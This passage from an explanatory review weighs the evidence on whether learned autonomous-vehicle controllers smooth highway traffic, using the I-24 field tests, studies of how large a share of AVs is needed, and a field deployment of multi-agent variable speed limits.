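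These patterns are consistent with the AVs smoothing traffic, but they have other possible explanations. AVs drove in certain lanes and on certain stretches of road, where traffic may have differed anyway. Vehicles near AVs were also slower on average, and a slower car can burn less fuel per second without burning less per mile. For example, a car that uses 1 milliliter per second at 10 meters per second uses about 8 percent more fuel over the same distance than one that uses 1.2 milliliters per second at 13 meters per second.

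Technical problems weaken the comparison further. It pools data from three mornings, but the Speed Planner went offline for about ten minutes on the first and responded slowly or not at all on the second. The whole fleet ran with a working server only on the third morning. The speed distributions are also inconclusive, because the paper's text describes speeds on that day as less variable than on the days without learned control, while a figure caption describes them as more variable.

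A later, more specific estimate puts energy savings at 15 to 20 percent for traffic near the controlled vehicles, not for the whole highway. It comes from brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a second-hand summary of a blog post by the Berkeley researchers, and is hard to verify without knowing how the researchers dealt with the missing comparison.

### Simple rules, AV shares and real drivers

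In these experiments, learned controllers beat hand-written ones most clearly at smoothing traffic when they don't know the conditions in advance. The evidence for a safety advantage is much weaker. MVCM had as few failures as the uncertainty-aware controller, and on I-24 the standard cruise control was responsible for keeping a safe distance. Toghi and colleagues' large reduction in failed merges was relative to selfish AVs that had also learned to drive, not to a simple rule.

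The share of AVs a controller needs depends largely on whether human drivers can get around them. On a single-lane ring, everyone has to follow the AV, and one AV in about 20 cars was enough. At Yan and Wu's intersections, an AV can hold back only its own lane, and the best results required a third to a half of all vehicles to be AVs. On a multi-lane highway, drivers can overtake an AV or move into the gap it leaves, so a share that works in a single-lane simulation may not be enough.

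Some gains grow only slowly with the share of AVs. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru, 2026) trained a single-agent controller on highway recordings and simulated different mixtures of AVs and IDM drivers. Going from no AVs to only AVs raised the road's capacity by 7.5 percent. The AVs improved fuel economy by 29 percent above 50 kilometers per hour, but by only 2 percent below that. Capacity also depended on the time gap the designer set for the AVs, so a hand-written controller with a shorter gap might produce some of the same increase.

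Only the ring-road and I-24 experiments put AVs among real drivers, and neither used policies that several AVs had learned together. The ring-road experiments used simple rules, and in one of them a trained person acted as the controller. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) tested hand-written rules with one AV in dense traffic on I-24. The strongest results from large-scale self-play, with or without human data, come from simulated or recorded traffic.

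Multi-agent reinforcement learning has been deployed on a real highway to set speed limits rather than to drive cars. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), the agents are electronic speed-limit signs, and every driver is part of the environment. Such a policy is much easier to test on the public than one that decides whether a car should pull into a gap, because a sign can't collide with anyone.
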